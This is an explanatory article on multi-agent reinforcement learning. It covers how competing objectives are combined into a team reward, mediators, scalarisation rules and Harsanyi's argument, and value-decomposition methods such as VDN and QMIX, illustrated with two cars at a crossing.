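# Combining competing objectives into one team reward in multi-agent reinforcement learning: learned mediators, mixing networks and simpler baselines

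## Agents, objectives and the meanings of "mediator"

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts itself so that actions with better results become more likely. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such programs into one environment, where the result of each one's action depends on what the others do. Researchers have applied it to traffic signals, air traffic control and the scheduling of electricity generators. Most of this work assumes a single objective, although real problems usually have several that conflict. The cheapest electricity may not be the cleanest, an example from *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019), and letting one driver through sooner can delay another. The learning rule, however, needs a single number to increase,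 so the objectives have to be combined. Designers can write that step by hand or leave part of it to a learned component.

### Two cars at a crossing

A red car and a blue car reach a crossing that has no lights. At every step each car either goes or waits. Each car is an *agent*, a learner that observes its surroundings, acts and receives reward, and its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. The *reward* is the number that follows each step. Suppose a car gets 5 for crossing safely, −1 for a step spent waiting and −15 for a collision. The *return* adds these rewards up over time and counts later ones for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

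G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, a car that waits one step and then crosses has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5.

Suppose the blue car drives straight in one time in five, and the way is always clear for the red car one step later. For the red car, waiting is then worth 3.5, and going is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−15) = 1. Each of these figures is a *Q-value*, the expected return after taking an action in a given situation. A real learner is not given the one-in-five figure and has to estimate Q-values from experience. If the red car's current policy is to go one time in five, its average expected return is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 3. The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus that average, here +0.5 for waiting and −2 for going.

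Learning methods use these quantities in two main ways, which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) explains in detail. Value-based methods such as Q-learning estimate the Q-values and pick the action with the highest Q-value. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. Many also train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the values.

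The example already combines two objectives. An *objective* is one quantity that training pushes a policy to increase, such as speed or safety ("policy objective" here does not refer to government policy). The reward above puts both into one number, counting one collision as equal to fifteen steps of waiting. The designer set this weighting by hand. If the designer had set the collision reward to −2, going would be worth 3.6 and waiting 3.5, so the same learning rule, working perfectly, would produce a car that drives into the crossing.

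### Who receives which reward

The usual formal frame for several agents is the *Markov game*. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

(S, N, (Aᵢ), (Oᵢ), T, (rᵢ))

where S is the set of states the world can be in, N the set of agents, Aᵢ the actions open to agent i, Oᵢ what agent i observes of the state, T the probabilities of the next state given the present one and everybody's actions, and rᵢ the reward of agent i. The important point is that rᵢ depends on all the actions. The red car's score depends on what the blue car does.

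In the simplest setting every agent receives the same reward. Both cars might get the sum of their two scores, whoever earned it. When each agent also has only a partial view, the result is a *Dec-POMDP*, short for decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. In Amato's notation it is

⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩

with a single reward function R for the whole set of agents I, a rule O for how likely each observation is, and a horizon H, the number of steps until the end. Finding the best policies in such a problem is very hard. Give each car two actions and two possible observations, "clear" and "not clear", and let the game run for five steps. By Amato's counting formula each car then has 2³¹ possible deterministic policies, about two billion, and the pair has 2⁶², more than four billion billion. Hence the reliance on learning methods that settle for a good policy without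 a guarantee that it is the best.

In another setting, all agents still receive the same reward, but it is a vector with one entry per objective, such as time lost or number of collisions. Rădulescu and colleagues warn against taking this for full cooperation. In their example, a group of friends let software agents, one per friend, choose a holiday. The friends all get the same holiday, with the same price, distance to the beach, hours of sun and number of museums nearby, but they may disagree about which holiday is best because each weighs those four things differently. The team has a common goal only when the same rule for weighing the entries applies to everybody. A shared rule was by far the most common assumption in the literature that Rădulescu and colleagues surveyed.

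Finally, each agent may have a reward of its own. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, illustrate the effect with football. Players who care only about winning will pass to a better-placed teammate. If each player is paid for the goals they score, the pass becomes less certain, though personal and common interest still roughly agree. If the opposing manager offers a much larger sum to the first player to score an own goal, the two interests conflict completely. Individual rewards can also be vectors, as when two commuters each weigh the cost of a taxi or train against the time it takes. *MOMAland* (2024), a set of test problems for learning with several agents and several objectives, describes this case as an open challenge when nobody knows in advance how the agents value the entries of their reward vectors.

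One way to combine individual rewards is to add them up and train every agent on the total. Ivanov and colleagues object that this makes the setting more cooperative without making the agents better at cooperating. Agents trained to forgo their own goals can be exploited by any selfish agent they meet later. The rewards may also represent people's interests. A carmaker can set the rewards of its vehicles but not those of the passengers, who will switch to another car if theirs always gives way. The objection is weaker when one owner runs all the agents and cares only about the total, as with the machines in a factory, and Ivanov and colleagues accept that maximising the total is a legitimate problem in its own right. Whether a team reward is appropriate therefore depends on whose interests the separate rewards represent, which has to be judged from the application because training cannot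 reveal it.

### Training together, acting apart

A designer can record everything that both cars observe and do in a simulator, but on the road each car has little more than its own sensors. *Centralised training with decentralised execution* therefore uses information about all the agents during training but gives each policy only its own agent's observations, so the policy still works when the other information is unavailable. Typically, each car has its own policy and the pair has one critic, which receives both cars' histories and which the designer discards after training. Amato contrasts this approach with fully centralised control, where the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and with fully decentralised learning, where each agent has only its own data even during training.

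Even when agents share information, they still have to work out how much each of them contributed to a shared reward, which is the problem of *credit assignment*. If the red car waits and the blue car crosses, both receive the same reward, which does not show whether the wait was sensible or pointless. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways in which credit assignment goes wrong. An agent may receive "spurious" rewards, which rise and fall because of something a teammate did out of its view. Or an agent may become "lazy". For example, in a two-player football team rewarded by the number of goals, one player may become the better scorer. The outcome is then worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves. Du and colleagues attribute laziness to decentralised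 agents that cannot determine their own contribution. However, Sunehag and colleagues also produced it in a centralised learner that pooled both agents' observations and controlled them both, where one agent did the work and the other stayed idle.

One remedy is the *difference reward*, which pays an agent the team's reward minus what the team would have received without that agent. Computing it takes knowledge of the whole system that designers often lack. Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients (COMA), a method that Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates a similar quantity from a learned critic. It compares the team's Q-value for what everybody did with the average over the other things agent i might have done, holding the rest of the team fixed:

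Aᵢ = Q(h, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | hᵢ) Q(h, a′, a₋ᵢ)

Here h stands for the agents' histories, a for their actions, a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except agent i, and πᵢ for agent i's policy; the sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′. At the crossing, let the team reward be the sum of the two cars' rewards and suppose the blue car has gone. The team's return is 5 + 3.5 = 8.5 if the red car waits and −30 if it goes too. If the red car goes one time in five, the return averages 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 8.5 = 0.8, so the red car's credit is 7.7 for waiting and −30.8 for going. The blue car's action is the same in both terms of the subtraction, so the comparison is only between the red car's actions. The method improves the red car's feedback but does not address how to choose the team reward.

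Two simpler methods recur as points of comparison. Both build on PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a single-agent policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy. PPO takes the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one and increases the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A, where A is the advantage and clip keeps ρ within the given range. With ε at 0.2, making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as before does not increase this objective further. *IPPO*, or independent PPO, applies PPO to each agent, with a value estimate based on that agent's own history. It is a form of independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment, which keeps changing as they learn. *MAPPO*, or multi-agent PPO, replaces the individual estimate with a critic that takes the whole team's situation as input. Amato points out that with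 a shared reward, all agents in MAPPO learn from the same joint advantage, without COMA's agent-by-agent comparison. Amato also notes that standard versions of IPPO train one network on all the agents' data, so they are not fully independent.

### Where objectives can be combined

The most direct place to combine objectives is the reward. The designer multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results, which gives the learner an ordinary problem with a single reward. The reward can also include a learned term. Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward (LIIR), a 2019 method, adds a learned bonus to each agent's reward but adjusts the bonuses to raise the original team return. Amato explains that this redistributes credit without changing what is maximised.

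The designer can instead keep a separate value estimate for each objective or agent and combine the estimates, as a mixing network does for the agents of a team. If the combining rule is a sum with fixed weights and the agents' policies are held fixed, this gives the same result as combining the rewards first, because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values. The results can differ if the rule is nonlinear, for example if speed gets no credit until safety passes a threshold.

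Objectives can also be combined through their gradients, the directions in which training changes a policy's parameters. Each objective produces its own gradient, and a further rule reconciles them. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) also works at the gradient level, though it does not strictly blend two objectives. An agent still pursues its own return, but its update accounts for the effect on what the other agent will learn next. Ivanov and colleagues note that LOLA handles only two players, needs access to the rules by which the environment changes, and needs to read the other player's parameters or else performs worse with a guess at them.

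The last opportunity to combine the objectives is when the agents act. Sunehag and colleagues describe a 2003 scheme by Russell and Zimdars in which each agent learns Q-values from its own reward, and a central chooser adds them up and picks the joint action with the highest total. At the crossing, both cars would have to send their estimates to one place while moving, which decentralised execution is meant to avoid.

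### What counts as a mediator

"Learned mediator" is not a settled term. The strictest usage is in game theory, where Ivanov and colleagues, following Monderer and Tennenholtz, define a mediator as something that acts only for the players who agree to it. At the crossing, it would be a service to which either driver could choose to hand over the wheel for a few seconds.

Even within game theory, mediators have different powers. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) separates weak mediators, whose recommendations a player may ignore, from strong ones, which leave a player less freedom after opting in. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) describes a mediator that cannot communicate with the players but promises them payments if certain outcomes occur. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the mediator is an additional learner that has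 its own policy and alternates updates with the agents.

Two papers use "mediator" in senses unrelated to combining rewards. *Survey of LLM Agent Communication with MCP* (2025) uses it for a software pattern in which a supervisor agent routes messages between language models. *ProMediate* (2025) tests language models that join a negotiation among several parties and decide when to speak. People also use "mediator" loosely for any learned component that weighs or mixes the signals of several agents, which would include a mixing network.

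A mixing network is used with agents that already share a reward, and they can't opt out of it. A mediator in the game-theoretic sense must leave each agent at least as well off as it would be alone, or that agent will opt out. From here on, "mediator" means a learned component for agents with different interests that either acts for those that accept it or changes their roles or rewards. A network that combines the value estimates of agents on one team is a mixing network, whatever its designers call it.

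## Deciding what the team reward should measure

Before training starts, somebody has to decide which results count as good for the team. When the results arrive as several scores, the decision takes the form of a *scalarisation rule*, a function that turns a list of scores v = (v₁, …, vₘ) into one number. Three common rules are

- the weighted sum, w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ, where the preference weights w are at least zero and add up to one;
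- the minimum, min(v₁, …, vₘ);
- the product, v₁ × v₂ × … × vₘ.

### Three outcomes for two commuters

Suppose the red car and the blue car drive to work every day and one planner picks both routes. The planner can bring about three outcomes, scored by the minutes that red and blue save:

X = (4, 0), Y = (0, 4), Z = (1.5, 1.5)

All three lie on the *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes in which no score can rise without another falling. In a move from Z to X, for instance, red gains 2.5 minutes and blue loses 1.5.

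If red's minutes have weight w and blue's have weight 1 − w, then X scores 4w, Y scores 4(1 − w), and Z scores 1.5 for any w. Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so the better of X and Y scores at least 2, and no weighted sum ranks Z first. The minimum of red's and blue's minutes does rank Z first, because it is 0 for X and Y and 1.5 for Z. The product also ranks Z first, since it is 0 for X and Y and 2.25 for Z.

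The great practical advantage of the weighted sum is that it works with any existing algorithm, because it reduces to one summed reward at every step, as *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes. The minimum and the product of two returns have no such step-by-step reward, because the value of saving the blue car another minute depends on how many minutes each car has already saved. Language model developers also rely on sums, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). They add up scores for qualities such as correctness, format and safety, and then have to keep any one score from dominating the training.

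A weighted sum allows any objective to be traded for any other. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that enough user satisfaction can then offset a breach of safety or privacy, which no amount of satisfaction should do.

The minimum rules out that kind of trade, because gains in other scores don't raise the lowest one. But it also rules out trades that give up very little for a large gain. For example, it ranks Z above (1.4, 100), even though the second outcome gives blue 98.5 more minutes and red only six seconds less. Nor does the learner get any credit for improving a score other than the lowest.

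The product is a compromise that favours the car that is behind without ignoring the other. Saving one more minute doubles the product if the car had saved one minute, but raises it by a quarter if the car had saved four. This rule would accept (1.4, 100). In bargaining theory it is called the *Nash product*, and each score measures what a party gains compared with having no agreement.

### Units and zero points

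If someone records blue's savings in tenths of a minute, the traffic stays the same but the scores become X = (4, 0), Y = (0, 40) and Z = (1.5, 15). With equal weights, X and Y used to tie at 2. Now X scores 2, Z 8.25 and Y 20, so the blue car goes ahead every day.

The minimum also depends on the units. An outcome that saves red four minutes and blue half a minute would now count as (4, 5) and beat Z with a minimum of 4, although its minimum in minutes is only 0.5. Changing blue's unit does not affect the ranking by product, because it multiplies every product by ten.

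The product fails a different one. If we measure the savings against a baseline ten minutes slower for both cars, X becomes (14, 10), with a product of 140. Y's product is also 140, while Z becomes (11.5, 11.5), with a product of about 132, so the product no longer picks Z. With negative scores, the product can even rank a collision above a safe crossing. Two cars that collide at the crossing get −15 each, which gives a product of 225, far higher than the 17.5 for one car crossing while the other waits a step. Using the product therefore requires a meaningful zero point, such as what each party would get alone, and scores that stay above it.

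The usual remedy for mismatched units is normalisation, which rescales every objective to run from 0 at its worst to 1 at its best. This restores the tie between X and Y, but it makes the effective weights depend on which outcomes set the range. If we add a traffic jam that delays red by four minutes and saves blue no time, (−4, 0), red's scale covers eight minutes and blue's only four. With equal weights, X then scores 0.5 and Y 0.75, so an outcome nobody would choose has broken the tie.

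It is therefore safer to think of weights as exchange rates. The two drivers could dispute a rate of "one minute of blue's time for one minute of red's", but they couldn't interpret a "half and half" weighting without knowing the units. The designer can choose the exchange rate first, calculate the weights from it, and recalculate them whenever the units or ranges change.

### Scoring the average or averaging the scores

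The planner has another option, which is to toss a coin every morning between X and Y. On average each car then saves two minutes, but on any given day one of them saves nothing. How good this is depends on whether the planner averages first and then applies the rule, or applies the rule to each day and then averages:

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Coin toss, averaged first | Coin toss, scored day by day |
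|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 4 | 0 |

Whether we average or score first makes no difference for the weighted sum, but it reverses the ranking of the coin toss and Z for the minimum and the product. In the multi-objective literature, averaging first is called *scalarised expected returns* and scoring first is called *expected scalarised returns*.

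Whether to average first or score each outcome first depends on whether the decision repeats. Over 250 working days the tosses roughly even out, and each commuter saves about 500 minutes instead of the 375 that Z would give, so averaging first seems fair enough. If the decision is made only once, such as which of two patients gets an ambulance, the patient who loses never receives the average, and scoring each outcome first describes the situation better.

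The coin toss also weakens the complaint that weighted sums miss outcomes like Z. On average, both cars get more from the toss than from Z, so Z is no longer on the Pareto front of average scores. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, the average score vectors that an agent can reach with randomised policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Every Pareto-optimal point of that polytope has the highest weighted sum for some strictly positive weights.

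This is less helpful than it sounds, because the coin toss calls for equal weights, and "always X" scores just as well under those. A learner may therefore settle on "always X" and leave blue with nothing. The toss also needs a coin that both cars can see, since they can't reproduce it by randomising separately. A shared calendar (red on odd dates, blue on even ones) would also work.

Scoring day by day can't reward variety for its own sake. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers outputs that can each satisfy only one of several reward functions. If the scoring rule treats the reward functions alike, every successful output gets the same score, so a mixture of them scores no better than one repeated.

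### Harsanyi's argument for adding

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave what is still the best-known argument for combining a group's interests in a weighted sum. It starts from four conditions on each person's preferences among gambles, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains in everyday terms. *Completeness* means that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Independence* means that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers tossing a coin for an apple or chocolate to tossing the same coin for a banana or chocolate. *Continuity* means that if an option ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as that option. Someone whose preferences meet all four conditions chooses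 as if they were maximising the average of some numerical utility.

Harsanyi assumed that each member of the group meets these conditions, and so does whoever chooses on the group's behalf. He also assumed that the chooser goes along with the members whenever they all agree. It follows that the chooser maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

The commuter example shows how the alternatives fail. Suppose each commuter's utility is the number of minutes saved. Both then prefer the coin toss between X and Y, worth 2 to each, to Z, worth 1.5. A planner who averages the daily minimum picks Z, although both commuters prefer the toss. A planner who takes the minimum of the averages picks the toss but violates independence, because this planner values X and Y equally, at 0, but values a toss between them at 2.

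Many people would accept that breach because the toss, unlike always choosing X, gives both drivers a chance. Anyone who cares about fair chances in this way has a reason to reject independence for group decisions, and if they reject it, the argument for adding no longer applies.

Even those who accept Harsanyi's theorem still have to find the weights. As the forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out, the theorem allows some people's votes to count more than others'. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that an impartial person would imagine an equal chance of being anyone in the group and would therefore maximise the average. But multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten changes none of that person's choices, so equal weights bring back the problem of units, this time between people.

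The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about what will happen. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) examines the case where beliefs differ. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan, but a robot that maximizes the sum of their values with fixed, equal weights would split the cake.

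Desai and colleagues prove that a policy for two such owners is Pareto optimal only if, at each step, it maximises

w₁ P₁(o) E₁[U₁] + w₂ P₂(o) E₂[U₂]

for some starting weights w₁ and w₂. Here Pᵢ(o) is the probability that owner i's beliefs gave to what the robot has observed so far, and Eᵢ[Uᵢ] is owner i's utility as owner i would predict it. With equal starting weights, a red cake leaves Alice with 0.45 and Bob with 0.05, a ratio of nine to one, and the cake goes to Alice. In effect the owners have made a bet, with influence over the robot as the stake. If their beliefs agree, the ratio never moves and Harsanyi's fixed sum returns.

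In a small grid test, one of an agent's two owners believed that every move would succeed and wanted the agent to reach goal 1. The other believed that one move in five would fail and wanted goal 2. The agent set off for goal 2, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned towards goal 1. At that point the second owner's forecast of future reward dropped sharply. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that an owner in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation, so an agreement that looked good to both owners beforehand may not last once one of them starts to lose out.

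### Why training cannot choose the weights by itself

In the cake example, a formula adjusts the weights from a starting point that the owners negotiated. Letting training find the weights along with the policy is a tempting further step.

Suppose it does, and both the policy and the weights change to increase the weighted sum. With the outcome at X, shifting weight from blue to red raises the sum until red has all the weight and the sum is 4. A run that starts nearer to Y ends at Y, also with a sum of 4. The sum has doubled from 2 only because one of the drivers is no longer counted, and no driver saves more time than before. With speed and safety as the objectives, the weight would likewise end up on whichever was easier to score highly on or was measured on a larger numerical scale.

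Training the weights to lower the weighted sum, while the policy is still trained to raise it, avoids this problem. The lowest weighted sum that any weights can produce is the smallest score, an identity that Lin and colleagues use to measure how far a set of policies is from equilibrium. The smallest score is 0 for X, 0 for Y and 1.5 for Z, and the *maximin* rule chooses the outcome whose smallest score is highest. The weights are now learned in a meaningful sense, but the designer still set the criterion by deciding that the weights should minimize the sum.

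Training may still miss Z, because Z is never the best reply to any weights. If the policy and the weights take turns updating, the weights move to blue whenever the outcome is X, the policy then switches to Y, the weights move back to red, and the cycle repeats. Averaged over the cycle, the cars get (2, 2), which is the best outcome if the minimum in the table means the minimum of averages. A designer who wants no driver to lose out on any single day is using the table's other reading of the minimum, and wants Z.

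Any method that learns weights needs a standard that the weights can't alter, such as the worst score, a count of accidents or people's ratings of the results.

### Leaving the choice to people

Designers who can't name a standard in advance can postpone the decision by keeping the scores separate, training a range of policies that strike different balances, and letting people pick one after seeing the trade-offs. *LEMUR* (2026) does this with objectives learned from people's feedback, using a separate reward model for each kind of feedback. The most developed example with several agents is JUSTICE, a climate-policy model from *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025). It builds on RICE50+, an existing model of the world economy.

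JUSTICE has 12 agents, each standing for a large region of the world. Every simulated year from 2015 to 2300, an agent decides what share of its emissions to cut and what share of its output to save and invest, each in steps of 10%. That makes 121 possible actions per agent and about 10²⁵ combinations a year for the twelve. All the agents receive the same two rewards:

temperature reward = 1 / (global warming in °C)

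economic reward = sum of the regions' net economic output

Both formulas also involve value judgements. Going from 1 to 2 degrees of warming lowers the reward by half a point, and going from 3 to 4 lowers it by a twelfth of a point, so the first step counts six times as much. The economic reward counts a dollar the same in a rich region as in a poor one.

Biswas and colleagues normalised the two rewards, drew 100 pairs of weights, and trained a team for each pair with a version of MAPPO, repeating the experiment with 10 random seeds. They then discarded every policy that another one beat on both objectives, which left 22. From these they picked an economic policy, a climate policy and a compromise. For the climate policy, they chose one that leads to slightly more warming than the coolest of the 22 because it produces much more output, a trade-off that people can't see if they have to fix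 their weights beforehand.

The older model, RICE50+, maximises a single measure of welfare and so returns a single policy, which fell near the middle of JUSTICE's front. The compromise policy did slightly better on both objectives, but the margin means little because the two models simulate the climate differently. Over the long run, RICE50+ projects much lower temperatures than the roughly 3.5 degrees that the compromise policy reaches by 2300, which Biswas and colleagues attribute to the simpler climate model in RICE50+.

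Biswas and colleagues used the Gini index, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, to measure how unequally emissions were spread over the regions. The compromise policy had the lowest average index, while under RICE50+ the index rose to about 0.5 by 2100. No agent was trained to reduce inequality, so the compromise policy's low average is a by-product of two other objectives. Biswas and colleagues say that designing fair policies would take an explicit fairness objective.

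JUSTICE also does not address two of the harder problems, as its designers acknowledge. The regions share one reward, although real governments put their own countries first, and the front comes from weighted sums. Applied to the commuters, the same procedure would return X and Y but not Z, so people choosing from such a front may not see every achievable balance. Differences in units cause problems even at this stage, because the large numbers in the economic objective inflate hypervolume, the study's summary score for the whole front.

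### Is a single number enough?

Several scores are useful, but researchers disagree about whether one number is enough for training. *Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) argues that maximising a single reward could account for intelligence in general. On this view, one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and a solution to the general problem of maximising reward will cover the special cases, while a method made for a special case usually won't carry over. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) disputes this. It argues that multiple rewards are the more general case, since a single reward is just a list with one entry. It adds that linear weights miss some trade-offs and that certain preferences, such as "safety first, speed only to break ties", don't reduce to one number.

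They also point to animals, which value food more when hungry and water more when thirsty. This seems the weakest part of their case. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) observes that a single reward can handle weights that change with circumstances, because hunger can be part of the state on which the reward depends. Having many goals doesn't rule out a single reward either, but certain kinds of goal do, above all a limit on an average.

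Suppose the goal for the commuters is to save red as much time as possible, provided that blue saves at least one minute on average. Z meets the condition and X does not, so Z is better. If each is mixed half and half with Y, Z with Y averages (0.75, 2.75) and X with Y averages (2, 2). Both mixtures meet the condition, and the one with X is better for red, so the preference has flipped. This violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that a single reward cannot always express goals with such limits. The best plan for this goal is X on three days out of four and Y on the fourth, which averages (3, 1). A single reward never requires a mixture, because one of the pure outcomes always scores at least as well.

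Bowling and colleagues show that a reward that depends only on the latest step can express a goal if and only if the preferences behind it meet the four conditions in Harsanyi's argument and a fifth about time. Roughly, the fifth requires that adding the same step to the front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed factor, the discount.

Continuity is the condition that tends to bother people when safety is involved. With the original rewards in the crossing example, going is better whenever the chance of a collision is below 7.5%. A harsher penalty lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero. This kind of reward therefore can't represent the goal of someone who holds that no amount of saved time justifies any added risk to life. It also can't represent the goal of someone who finds two values impossible to compare, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*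 (2024) points out.

When somebody has already settled the trade-offs between goals, Silver and colleagues are right, and a single team reward loses nothing. Vamplew and colleagues have their strongest argument when nobody has settled them. They argue that the engineers of a self-driving car are mostly neither ethicists nor lawyers and may not be accountable for its use, so the engineers should hand over a set of visible trade-offs instead of hiding one in the reward. Separate scores also let an overseer change the balance later and find out which trade-off led to a bad result. They don't guarantee safety, since they help only with harms that somebody thought to score.

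A method like the one in JUSTICE also takes a lot of computing, because it trains a separate team for each combination of weights. Weights in steps of a tenth give 11 combinations for two objectives and 1,001 for five. *LEMUR* describes an approach common in multi-objective work that takes less computing, in which one network receives the weights as an extra input and learns to act well for all of them.

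## Combining the agents' value estimates with a mixing network

Once the team reward is set, agents can learn from it through *value decomposition*, which gives each agent its own Q-value estimate and combines the estimates into one prediction for the team. A single large network for the team's joint actions would face the exponential growth described earlier, and an agent that sees only part of the scene could not use it on its own. The main designs date from 2017 to 2021, and researchers were still modifying them in 2026.

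### Adding the estimates

Value-decomposition networks (VDN) simply add:

Q_tot = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Here Q_tot is the prediction for the team, and hᵢ and aᵢ are agent i's history and action, as before. Training compares Q_tot with a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next step.

Suppose that at the crossing the red car waits and the blue car goes, so the target is the team return of 8.5 calculated earlier. If red's network gives 2 for waiting and blue's gives 3 for going, the sum is 5, which is 3.5 too low. Both estimates have a weight of one in the sum, so training pushes both up equally. After training, each car picks the action with its own highest estimate, and these two actions together also give the highest sum.

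Neither car has its own reward here. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2018) contrast this with older schemes that add up values learned from individual rewards, in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Based On Team Reward*, the conference version of their 2017 paper. VDN learns the split from the team reward alone, and red's 2 need not be a forecast of red's own return. Estimates of −10 and 15 would give the same sum. In their tests on seven two-player maze tasks, with ten runs each, the designs built on this sum clearly beat both separate learners and a single learner controlling both players.

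Summing the agents' value estimates cannot capture that two actions are worth more together than apart. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the team gets 0 if both choose A, 1 if they differ and 8 if both choose B. The additive fit with the smallest squared error gives −1.5, 2.5 and 6.5. The agents still choose B, but because they value that outcome at 6.5 instead of 8, they would take a sure 7 over playing this game. Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026), in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran a two-step test with a safe 7 and a risky 8. The agents took the 7 with VDN, which sums their estimates, and got the 8 with a mixing network.

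### One pass through QMIX

QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network. *QMIX* (2018) introduced the method, and Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) describe it more fully in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

Each agent has a network with a memory, which reads the agent's latest observation and previous action and outputs a Q-value for every action available to the agent. The mixing network combines the Q-values of the agents' chosen actions into Q_tot. Its weights come from *hypernetworks*, separate networks that read the global state, so the mixing can change with the situation. QMIX takes the absolute value of every weight a hypernetwork produces, so raising an agent's Q-value can never lower Q_tot. The state does not go into the mixing network directly because the same restriction would then apply to it, and more traffic,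 for example, could never lower Q_tot.

Take the same moment at the crossing, with 2 for red's waiting and 3 for blue's going, and give the mixing network two hidden units. For this state, suppose that the hypernetworks produce first-layer weights of 1.0 (red) and −0.5 (blue) for one unit, and −0.5 and 0.5 for the other. After taking absolute values and adding the biases, which may be negative, we get

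unit 1 = ELU(1.0 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.5) = ELU(4) = 4

unit 2 = ELU(0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 − 3.5) = ELU(−1) = −0.63

ELU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns a negative x into eˣ − 1. With output weights of 1.5 and 1.0 and a final bias of 1, the prediction is

Q_tot = 1.5 × 4 + 1.0 × (−0.63) + 1 = 6.37

The target is still 8.5 if the mixer's estimate for the next step is right. In practice, that estimate comes from an older copy of the networks so that the target doesn't change with every update. The loss is the squared difference, (8.5 − 6.37)² ≈ 4.5, and training changes all the networks to reduce it.

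The strength of the error signal each car receives depends on how much Q_tot responds to that car's Q-value. For red, the response is 1.5 × 1.0 through unit 1 plus 1.0 × 0.37 × 0.5 through unit 2, or 1.68 in total, where 0.37 is the slope of ELU at −1. For blue, it is 1.5 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.37 × 0.5 = 0.93. Red's estimate therefore receives a signal about 1.8 times as strong as blue's, whereas VDN would send both the same signal. The network uses ELU because it has a slope for negative inputs. The more common ReLU turns every negative input into zero and has no slope there, so unit 2 would pass no error back to either car.

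Rashid and colleagues tested QMIX on battles in the video game StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one soldier and sees only that soldier's surroundings. QMIX learned faster than VDN, COMA and independent Q-learning and achieved better final results, especially on the harder maps and in battles with mixed types of soldier. It needed both the state input and the nonlinear layer to perform consistently well.

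### Why each agent can act alone

The agents discard the mixing network after training. This works only if their separate choices add up to the team's best choice, a condition known as *individual-global-max*:

argmax Q_tot(h, a) = (argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ))

"Argmax" means the action, or combination of actions, with the highest value. Non-negative weights guarantee the condition. If red switches to the action with its own highest Q-value while the other agents keep their actions, red's input to the mixer rises or stays the same, so Q_tot cannot fall. The same is true when blue switches, and so on through the team. Switching the agents one at a time therefore leads from any combination of actions to the one where each agent takes its own highest-valued action, without ever lowering Q_tot, so no combination has a higher Q_tot.

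The condition also helps during training, because the target is computed from the highest Q_tot at the next step. With ten agents and ten actions each, QMIX finds it from 100 Q-values instead of checking ten billion combinations of actions.

The proof covers only the mixer's prediction of the team's return, which may be wrong. Partial observation is one source of error, because an agent that can't tell two situations apart must rank its actions the same way in both. The restriction on the weights is another. Rashid and colleagues point out that a monotonic mixer can't represent any case in which an agent's best action depends on what another agent does at the same moment.

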